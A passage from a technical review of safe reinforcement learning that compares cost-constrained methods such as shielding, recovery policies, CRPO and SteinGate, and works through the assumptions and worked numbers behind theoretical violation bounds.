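| CPO | −0.12 | 25.67 | 4.23 | 61.26 |
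| PCPO | −0.73 | 5.67 | 3.13 | 51.65 |

The gated agent had a much lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian and, unlike CPO, earned a useful reward on PointGoal. But its cost on PointGoal was still nearly 50% above the limit of 25, and on PointCircle it was more than four times the limit. Liu and colleagues emphasise the ratio of reward to cost, where their method ranked first in both tasks. That ratio doesn't account for the limit, so a policy with a reward of 15 and a cost of 100 would score slightly higher than the gated agent's 0.146 on PointGoal.

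The baselines may also be weak. PPO-Lagrangian met the same limit on PointGoal in Belouadah and colleagues' tests, so its cost of 90 here suggests too little training or poor settings. Results also varied widely between seeds, and the standard deviation of CPO's cost on PointGoal (36.3) was larger than its mean.

In simulated glucose control, the method kept the blood sugar of ten virtual adults in the target range 82.0% of the time, compared with 77.3% for PPO. But their blood sugar was dangerously low 4.2% of the time, nearly twice PPO's 2.2%, even though separate hand-written rules withheld insulin when glucose was clearly too low.

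To train the risk predictor, the agent needs a violation signal for its past steps and enough examples of violations. If the predictor misses a hazard, the dangerous action goes ahead. Unlike SOOPER, the gate does not track accumulated cost, so it does not become stricter after high cost in the early steps. Limiting each action's risk does little to limit the total cost. The glucose tests used a threshold of 0.25. If each of 1,000 steps had a 0.25 chance of being unsafe, the expected cost would be 250, even with perfect predictions.

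### Adaptive shielding: a margin from recent errors

A robot's physics can also change between episodes, for example when it carries a heavier load or drives on a slippery floor. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) introduces a shield that adjusts to such changes. The shield represents the dynamics as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance and recalculates the weights from recent movements without retraining the policy.

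When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts a safety margin from each predicted distance to the hazard. The margin comes from conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a bound on the next one. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the bound is the second-largest error. The next error has at least a 98% chance of being no larger than this bound, as long as the errors are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

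Suppose this bound is 0.1. The shield subtracts it twice, once for errors about the robot and once for errors about its surroundings. An action with a predicted distance of 0.3 keeps a margin of 0.1 and passes, while one with a predicted distance of 0.15 fails. The shield picks at random from the passing actions with the largest margins. If none passes, it takes the sampled action with the best score.

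A robot's errors are not really exchangeable, because its behaviour and surroundings change. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that adjusts the bound over time. A sudden change, such as driving onto ice, can still cause an error larger than any recent one.

Their theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where δ is the permitted failure rate and ε̄ accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 0.02, the bound allows 20 unsafe steps in 1,000 even if a safe action is always available. If none is available at 5% of steps, it allows 69. The theorem does not limit ε̄, and at ε̄ = 1 the bound excludes nothing. Because the shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, a fast robot may have no safe action left by the time the shield responds.

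Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training term that discourages actions with high long-term cost. They tested this combination with two robots on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using a cost limit of zero and three seeds. They randomly varied gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia during training, then tested the policies on values outside the training range with extra obstacles. The combination balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true physical parameters. The robots were close enough to a hazard to trigger a full check in 7% to 29% of steps, and running time per episode rose by 5% to 45%.

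The shield needs a formula that calculates danger from a predicted state, for example by using the distance to each obstacle. If the formula leaves out vases, a better dynamics model will not help the robot avoid them. The shield also needs earlier data on how the robot moves. In these experiments, the data came from 1,000 episodes driven by an ordinary PPO policy. Running that policy on a real robot would be dangerous.

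### RECREG: a recovery policy and a risk budget

SOOPER's safe policy exists before training starts, but a recovery policy can also be learned alongside the main one. In Recovery RL, which Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2021, one policy pursues the task and another takes over when a learned critic predicts too much risk. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this critic is often too cautious because it evaluates the risk of the combined system. An unsafe task policy can make an action look dangerous even if the recovery policy could safely take over afterwards.

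RECREG instead estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the recovery policy. If this probability is below the step's risk budget, εₜ, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action for that step, and the task policy can propose another at the next step. RECREG also gives blocked actions a value of zero during training, so the task policy learns to stop proposing them. The convergence proof assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise a blocked action's value of zero could be higher than the value of an allowed action.

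The step budgets add up to at most ε, the permitted probability of a violation in the whole episode. If ε is 0.05 and the episode has 100 steps, an equal split allows 0.0005 per step. Unlike a fixed risk threshold, these budgets connect each of the gate's decisions to the safety of the whole episode.

Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem bounds the probability of a violation by ε if the recovery policy meets that limit from the start. The proof seems to omit the risk from recovery actions before the first task action. Suppose the shield blocks the first task action, and the recovery action that replaces it has a 4% chance of failing. If each of the 99 later task actions uses its full budget of 0.05%, the total probability of a violation is about 8.6%, above the limit of ε = 5%. Reserving part of ε for the recovery policy's initial risk would fix this.

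RECREG has three modes, all of which require knowledge of which states are unsafe. With exact transition probabilities, the shield works from the first episode. Without them, RECREG can estimate the probabilities from experience or learn the risk directly. With 100 states, a ten-step horizon and an error tolerance of 0.01, the guarantee for estimated probabilities requires on the order of 100 million visits to each combination of state and action, not counting a logarithmic factor. Those combinations include the dangerous actions that the shield should block.

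In small grid worlds and similar environments, the two modes that learn from experience usually reached the required safety probability, and most of the shortfalls were in larger environments. With exact knowledge, RECREG met the requirement in three of four environments and narrowly missed it in the other (0.951 instead of 0.96). Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version with a learned world model for the submarine game Seaquest. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so RECREG had to track past events as well as the current screen. It earned more reward than the other methods, with a low violation rate. However, if the learned model underestimates the risk, the shield can allow an action from which the recovery policy cannot recover.

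### CRPO and SteinGate: choosing what the next update is for

Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan introduced CRPO in 2020. After each batch of rollouts, CRPO checks whether the estimated cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance. If so, the next update raises reward and ignores cost. Otherwise, it lowers cost and ignores reward. With a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 1, an estimate of 24 leads to a reward update and an estimate of 28 to a cost update.

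CRPO needs only an estimate of the policy's average cost and has no multiplier to tune, but a wrong estimate can reverse its decision. If a policy's true cost is 30, above the limit, but the batch average is 24, below it, the next update may raise the cost further. CPO would at least search for a step predicted to stay within the limit.

CRPO's decision also depends only on the average cost, which can hide a few episodes with very high cost. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) uses the whole cost distribution instead. It divides each episode's cost by the limit, caps the result at 1, and compares the resulting distribution with a reference. The reference sets what share of episodes may have zero cost, what share may reach or exceed the limit, and how the rest should be spread between 0 and 1.

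The comparison uses a Stein discrepancy, a measure of how far a set of samples is from a known distribution. It can be calculated directly from the samples, without first estimating the distribution they came from. Chemingui and colleagues use it to bound the policy's risk:

risk ≤ risk under the reference + B × discrepancy,

where B is a constant that depends on the reference and on how the user defines risk. Suppose the reference has a risk of 0.02, B is 0.5 and the permitted risk is 0.05. A discrepancy of 0.04 gives a bound of 0.04, so the next update pursues reward. A discrepancy of 0.1 gives 0.07, so the next update only reduces cost.

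Chemingui and colleagues report that their method has fewer and less severe violations during training than methods based on average costs or fitted models of the worst runs, and that its rewards are competitive. They also prove that sufficiently small reward updates keep the risk within its limit with high probability.

SteinGate needs the true total cost of each rollout and a sensible reference. The gate stays open for a dangerous policy if the reference permits too many violations, and it can close for a safe one if the reference is too strict or has the wrong shape, because any difference from the reference raises the bound. A policy that always uses exactly 80% of its limit could fail for this reason. The comparison also treats a cost just above the limit the same as one a hundred times higher. Small batches of rollouts can also miss rare violations. If 5% of episodes break the limit,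 about one in five batches of 30 contains no violation.

A gate on updates can be combined with a gate on rollouts. Wendl and colleagues tested this by training with CRPO while SOOPER's switching rule controlled the real rollouts. The combination stayed safe during training but learned more slowly than SOOPER and ended with less reward. This suggests that most of SOOPER's safety comes from the switching rule and much of its reward comes from how it explores in simulation.

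## Two theorems: what can be guaranteed when costs must be estimated

CPO's per-update bound assumes exact cost estimates, and SOOPER's safety theorem assumes error bars that always contain the true value. Two theoretical results from October 2026 deal with estimated costs more directly. One bounds the average violation of an agent that cannot see the full state. The other guarantees that every policy stays within its limit during training, provided the learner starts with a safe policy. The two results use different measures of violation, which affects how much safety each guarantees.

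### Violation with and without cancellation

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a learner alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 35 and one with an expected cost of 15. Theorists add up the violation over K episodes in two ways:

weak violation = max( 0, Σ (J_C(πₖ) − d) )

strong violation = Σ max( 0, J_C(πₖ) − d ).

The weak version adds 10 for the first policy and subtracts 10 for the second, so it is 0 after 1,000 episodes. The strong version adds only the excesses, so it reaches 5,000. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the two versions soft and hard violation.

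Weak violation is a reasonable measure if training takes place in a simulator, because the learner can store all its policies and draw one at random for each episode after deployment. The expected cost is then the average over the stored policies, which is 25 here. But during real-world training, it makes little sense to let low-cost episodes cancel high-cost ones. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving very carefully in one episode does not make up for hitting a wall in the previous one. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe errors can cause irreversible harm.

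This cancellation can occur in ordinary Lagrangian methods because their policies can keep oscillating, like the frictionless robot at the fork. The weak violation can then stay small while the strong violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

A bound on strong violation also limits how many policies can be badly unsafe. If the total violation after K episodes is at most 100√K, the average excess after 10,000 episodes is at most 1, so at most 20% of the policies can exceed the cost limit by 5 or more. After a million episodes, at most 2% can.

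Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved a strong bound that grows as √K, but their algorithm was slow to compute. The faster method from 2024 had a bound that grows as K^0.93. If the hidden constants were 1, that would allow an average excess of 0.38 per episode after a million episodes, compared with 0.001 for √K. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) then achieved the √K rate with an efficient method.

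Zuo and colleagues reduce the strong violation to a nearly constant total by training under a stricter limit, with a safety margin that shrinks as the learner gathers data. With weak counting, the margins only have to match the errors in total, but with strong counting, each margin has to cover the error in its own episode. If the errors in two episodes are 8 and 2, margins of 5 and 5 match the total, but the first policy still exceeds the limit by 3. Their algorithm therefore makes the margin shrink no faster than the errors. It also damps the oscillation by rewarding some randomness in the policy and pulling the multiplier towards zero. These changes slow the approach to the best reward.

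Even strong violation is based on each policy's expected cost. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the two policies, instead of alternating. The coin toss can count as part of a single policy with an expected cost of 25, so the strong violation is 0, although half of the episodes still use the policy with an expected cost of 35.

### Hidden states and a short memory

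Zaccaria and colleagues study the constrained partially observable Markov decision process. It has the same reward, cost and limit as a CMDP, but the agent receives only an observation, such as "near a hazard", which several states can produce. The best action may depend on the agent's entire history of observations and actions, which gets longer at every step.

The method replaces the full history with a window of the last l actions and l + 1 observations. For each window, it calculates the probability of each hidden state as if the episode had started with that window. Averaging over the hidden states with these probabilities gives each window a reward, a cost and transition probabilities to the next window. The windows then act as the states of an ordinary finite-state CMDP.

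This works only if old observations stop mattering. The formal assumption, called filter stability, is that when two agents with different pasts take the same action and receive the same observation, their beliefs about the hidden state move closer together by at least a factor of 1 − κ, for some κ between 0 and 1. A task in which a sign at the start shows which corridor is dangerous can violate this assumption, because the agent may need to remember the sign long after it has left the window.

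Under filter stability, a policy's expected cost in the window model differs from its true expected cost by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)².

With κ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and l = 4, this is 12.5, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 10 when each step costs at most 1. Reducing the 12.5 to 0.1 requires a window of 11 actions. The algorithm stores values for every possible window, and with five possible observations and four actions, there are about 800,000 windows of length 4 and about 10¹⁵ of length 11.

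### An oracle with bounded error

The learning algorithm is a Lagrangian method. For each policy, it needs estimates of the expected cost and of the value of every action in every window, including the cost penalty. Zaccaria and colleagues assume an estimation oracle that supplies both. Unlike an oracle cost, these estimates can be wrong, but the average absolute error of each is at most δ_est.

Let d be the true limit, d′ the limit used in the window model and ξ the slack, which is how far below d′ some policy can get. After K training iterations,

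average violation ≤ max(0, d′ − d + δ(l)) + 2(ξ + 1) δ_est + terms that shrink as 1/√K

reward gap ≤ 2δ(l) + max(0, d − d′ + δ(l)) / ((1 − γ)ξ) + 2(ξ + 1) δ_est / ((1 − γ)ξ) + terms that shrink as 1/√K.

The reward gap is the average shortfall from the best policy that uses the full history. With γ = 0.9 and a slack of 0.475, an oracle error of 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the violation bound and 0.62 to the reward bound. The theorem does not correct bias in the cost critic, so a critic whose estimates are consistently too low by 1 would add about 3 to the violation bound.

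Setting d′ to d − δ(l) removes the first violation term, because any policy that meets the stricter limit in the window model also meets the true one. However, this loosens the reward bound and reduces the slack, and it is impossible if δ(l) is larger than d.

In one version of the oracle, the agent follows its current policy for τ steps and uses the same rollout to train a reward critic and a cost critic. Longer rollouts reduce both the sampling error, which falls roughly as log τ / √τ, and the influence of the critics' starting values. They do not reduce the error from the short window or from critics too simple to represent the true values. Those two errors set a floor. Halving the error above it takes about 16 times as much data, because the learner needs four times as many iterations, each with rollouts four times as long.

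Zaccaria and colleagues assume this error rate instead of proving it for their algorithm. The rate holds only if every policy during training keeps exploring widely, and they acknowledge that their policy update does not ensure this. Their violation measure is also weak because it takes the average before discarding negative values, so a learner that alternated between costs of 35 and 15 would score zero. They note that the guarantee does not cover individual iterations or the final policy.

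### What partial observation cost in a gridworld

Their experiments use a grid of 49 cells in which an agent must reach a goal on the opposite side. It receives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. A random move replaces the intended one 30% of the time. The agent sees one of five labels: safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal. A random label replaces the usual one 10% of the time. The discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on discounted cost is about 0.692.

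To find out how much reward is available, Zaccaria and colleagues first used planning software that knows exactly how the grid works:

| What the planner can use | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position, with the limit | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Labels only, with the limit | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Labels only, without the limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |

Reward is about 18% lower when the policy cannot observe the exact position. Removing the cost limit recovers nearly two-thirds of this loss, but the cost is then almost twice the limit. When only labels are available, the constrained policy tends to exit unsafe cells along the edge of the grid instead of through the central corridor.

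The learned policies did worse on cost. These are averages over all the policies from 10,000 training iterations:

| Past actions in the window | Reward | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

A longer memory improved both reward and safety, as the theory predicts, but even the longest window left the average cost a third above the limit. Sampling error probably explains none of this excess, since the main experiments gave the learner exact values within the window model. In a separate test, estimating the values from 64 rollouts per iteration generally added further bias to both reward and cost.

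These excesses are consistent with the theorem. With a slack of 0.475, even with exact estimates and no window error, the terms that shrink as 1/√K add up to about 3.6 after 10,000 iterations, which is five times the limit. Reducing their sum to 0.1 would take about 13 million iterations. The experiments also used larger policy steps than the theorem prescribes. With the prescribed steps, which were 380 to 3,000 times smaller at 1,000 iterations, violations fell further but the reward improved much more slowly.

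### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, aim for zero violation by every policy the agent uses, so good episodes cannot offset bad ones. Their agent has several objectives, such as speed and low energy use, and a user specifies how much each one matters. The agent cannot solve the problem without constraints and then delete the unsafe policies, because the unconstrained search may already have discarded the best safe policy. For example, the search discards a safe policy that scores 8 on both objectives if an unsafe one scores 10 on both.

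How much the agent can guarantee depends on what it knows at the start:

| Known at the start | Guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ |
|---|---|
| A strictly safe policy and its expected costs | No violation by any policy |
| A strictly safe policy, but not its costs | No violation by any policy, after a longer preparation |
| Only that such a policy exists | Total violation below a constant, however long training lasts |

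A strictly safe policy has an expected cost below the limit, and the difference is its margin. Liu, Zhou and colleagues had already shown, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), that with a single objective, zero violation is possible when such a policy is known, and bounded violation is possible when none is known.

In the first case, the algorithm looks for a candidate policy using optimistic estimates of reward and cost, so that it does not rule out good policies too early. It then calculates a pessimistic upper bound on the candidate's expected cost, U, using the highest step costs and the worst transition probabilities that fit the data. Before each episode, it chooses at random between the safe policy and the candidate. With a single limit d and a safe policy whose cost is c₀, the probability of choosing the safe policy is

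ψ = (U − d) / (U − c₀)

if U is above d, and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 25, a safe cost of 15 and an upper bound of 40, ψ is 0.6. The expected cost is then at most 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 40 = 25. If the safe policy costs 23 instead, the algorithm has to choose it 88% of the time.

The theorem counts this random choice as part of the policy, so it permits the coin toss from the earlier example. In 40% of episodes, the agent follows a candidate whose expected cost may be as high as 40. In the first episode, the candidate acts at random and the algorithm has no data about its cost. If episodes have 100 steps, the algorithm assumes that all 100 could be unsafe and chooses the safe policy with 88% probability. Otherwise, the agent acts at random for the entire episode. Individual episodes can therefore exceed the limit despite the "zero violation" guarantee. Unlike SOOPER's safe policy, this one cannot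 take over partway through an episode.

### Measuring the safe policy first

If the learner doesn't know the safe policy's cost, it begins with an estimation phase in which it follows only that policy. This is safe because the policy meets the limit even though the learner doesn't yet know by how much. After t episodes, the learner has an average cost and an error bar,

e = H √( ln(4nT/δ) / (2t) ),

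where H is the highest possible cost of an episode, n is the number of constraints and T is the total number of episodes planned. The phase ends when the average cost is at least 3e below the limit for every constraint. The learner then uses the average plus e as a cautious estimate of the safe policy's cost.

Suppose the average cost is 16 and e is 3. The learner stops because 16 + 9 = 25, and it uses 19 as its cautious estimate of the cost. With high probability, the true cost is between 13 and 19. The stopping rule ensures that the cautious estimate uses up at most half of the true margin, so the learner still has room to try other policies.

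With high probability, the phase lasts no longer than 1 + 8H² ln(4nT/δ) / margin² episodes. For 100-step episodes, one constraint, a million planned episodes and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Margin of the safe policy | Longest estimation phase |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14,559 episodes |
| 5 | 58,233 episodes |
| 2 | 363,951 episodes |
| 1 | about 1.46 million episodes |

Halving the margin quadruples the time needed. With a margin of 1, the bound exceeds the planned million episodes, so the theorem no longer applies.

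A small margin also slows later learning, because the agent spends more episodes on the safe policy. The main term in the bound on lost performance is proportional to H² / margin² and shrinks as 1/√T. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the term, and the agent needs 16 times as many episodes to return it to its earlier value. The bound is very loose. With 100 states, four actions, 100 steps, a margin of 10 and hidden constants of 1, it takes about 4 × 10²⁰ episodes to guarantee a loss of at most 10, a tenth of the highest possible reward. Li and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how much less data the algorithm would need in practice.

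All of these guarantees allow a total failure probability of δ. With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every policy in the run meets its limits, but there is no guarantee in the remaining cases.

### Without a known safe policy

When the learner knows only that a strictly safe policy exists, it must find one by trial and error. One part of the algorithm looks for policies with low costs, while another gives more weight to the constraints that those policies satisfy least well. Once the total slack in the recorded costs is large enough on every constraint, the learner uses a random mixture of all the policies it has tried as its safe policy. The mixture can include a policy with a cost of 35 alongside one with a cost of 5, because their average is 20.

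The agent may exceed its limits throughout this search, but with high probability every later policy meets them. The total violation is at most H times the length of the search, however long training continues afterwards. But the search itself can be long. With the same numbers as before and a best possible margin of 10, the bound on its length is on the order of 4 × 10¹⁰ episodes.

Li and colleagues also describe a version that explores before the user has set priorities among the objectives. It collects data with safe policies and can later calculate a policy for any priorities without further interaction. It offers the same safety guarantees, but its performance bound is somewhat looser.

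### Which assumptions deep reinforcement learning meets

| Assumption | Needed for | In deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy has an expected cost below the limit | Both theorems | Usually true for a positive limit |
| Recorded costs are correct on average | Both theorems | True in Safety Gym, but not for costs from a learned model |
| The learner has a strictly safe policy | Zero violation | Sometimes true |
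| States or windows are few enough to list | Both theorems | False for most robots |
| Estimation errors have a valid bound | Both theorems | Usually unknown for neural network critics |
| Old observations lose their influence | Partial observation | Depends on the task |

The first assumption fails when the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative. The third is often realistic. For example, a car that stays parked is strictly safe if nothing can run into it, and Li and colleagues suggest a cautious, rule-based driving controller.

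Having to list all the states is a much bigger obstacle. The humanoid in the original CPO experiments had 102 state variables, and dividing each into ten ranges would give 10¹⁰² combinations. Li and colleagues' error bars shrink only when the agent returns to the same state and repeats the same action. A robot with continuous sensors almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the upper bound U would stay near its maximum and the safe policy would keep control most of the time.

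A neural network critic avoids this by generalising from similar states, but its error has no known bound. Researchers can measure a critic's average error by running many episodes, as Gao and colleagues did for MICE. The oracle assumption is harder to check because it must hold for every action in every window and for every policy that appears during training.

Zhou and colleagues bring the theory closer to practice by allowing continuous states. They assume that a small number of features determines the probabilities of the next state, and their algorithm learns those features from data. Their bounds depend on the number of features and actions, not the number of states. However, they also assume a finite list of candidate models that includes the true one, and a way to sample states that the current policy would visit. The bounds do not count the full runs needed to reach those states.

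Zhou and colleagues also separate the policy the algorithm returns from the one it uses during training, which sometimes takes random actions to collect data. The best weak-violation bound grows as √K for the returned policies and as K^(3/4) for the training ones. If the hidden constants were 1, these bounds would allow average violations of 0.01 and 0.1 after 10,000 rounds. They also tested an approximate neural network version on a Safety Gym task, but their theorem does not cover it, because a network with continuous weights has infinitely many possible settings.
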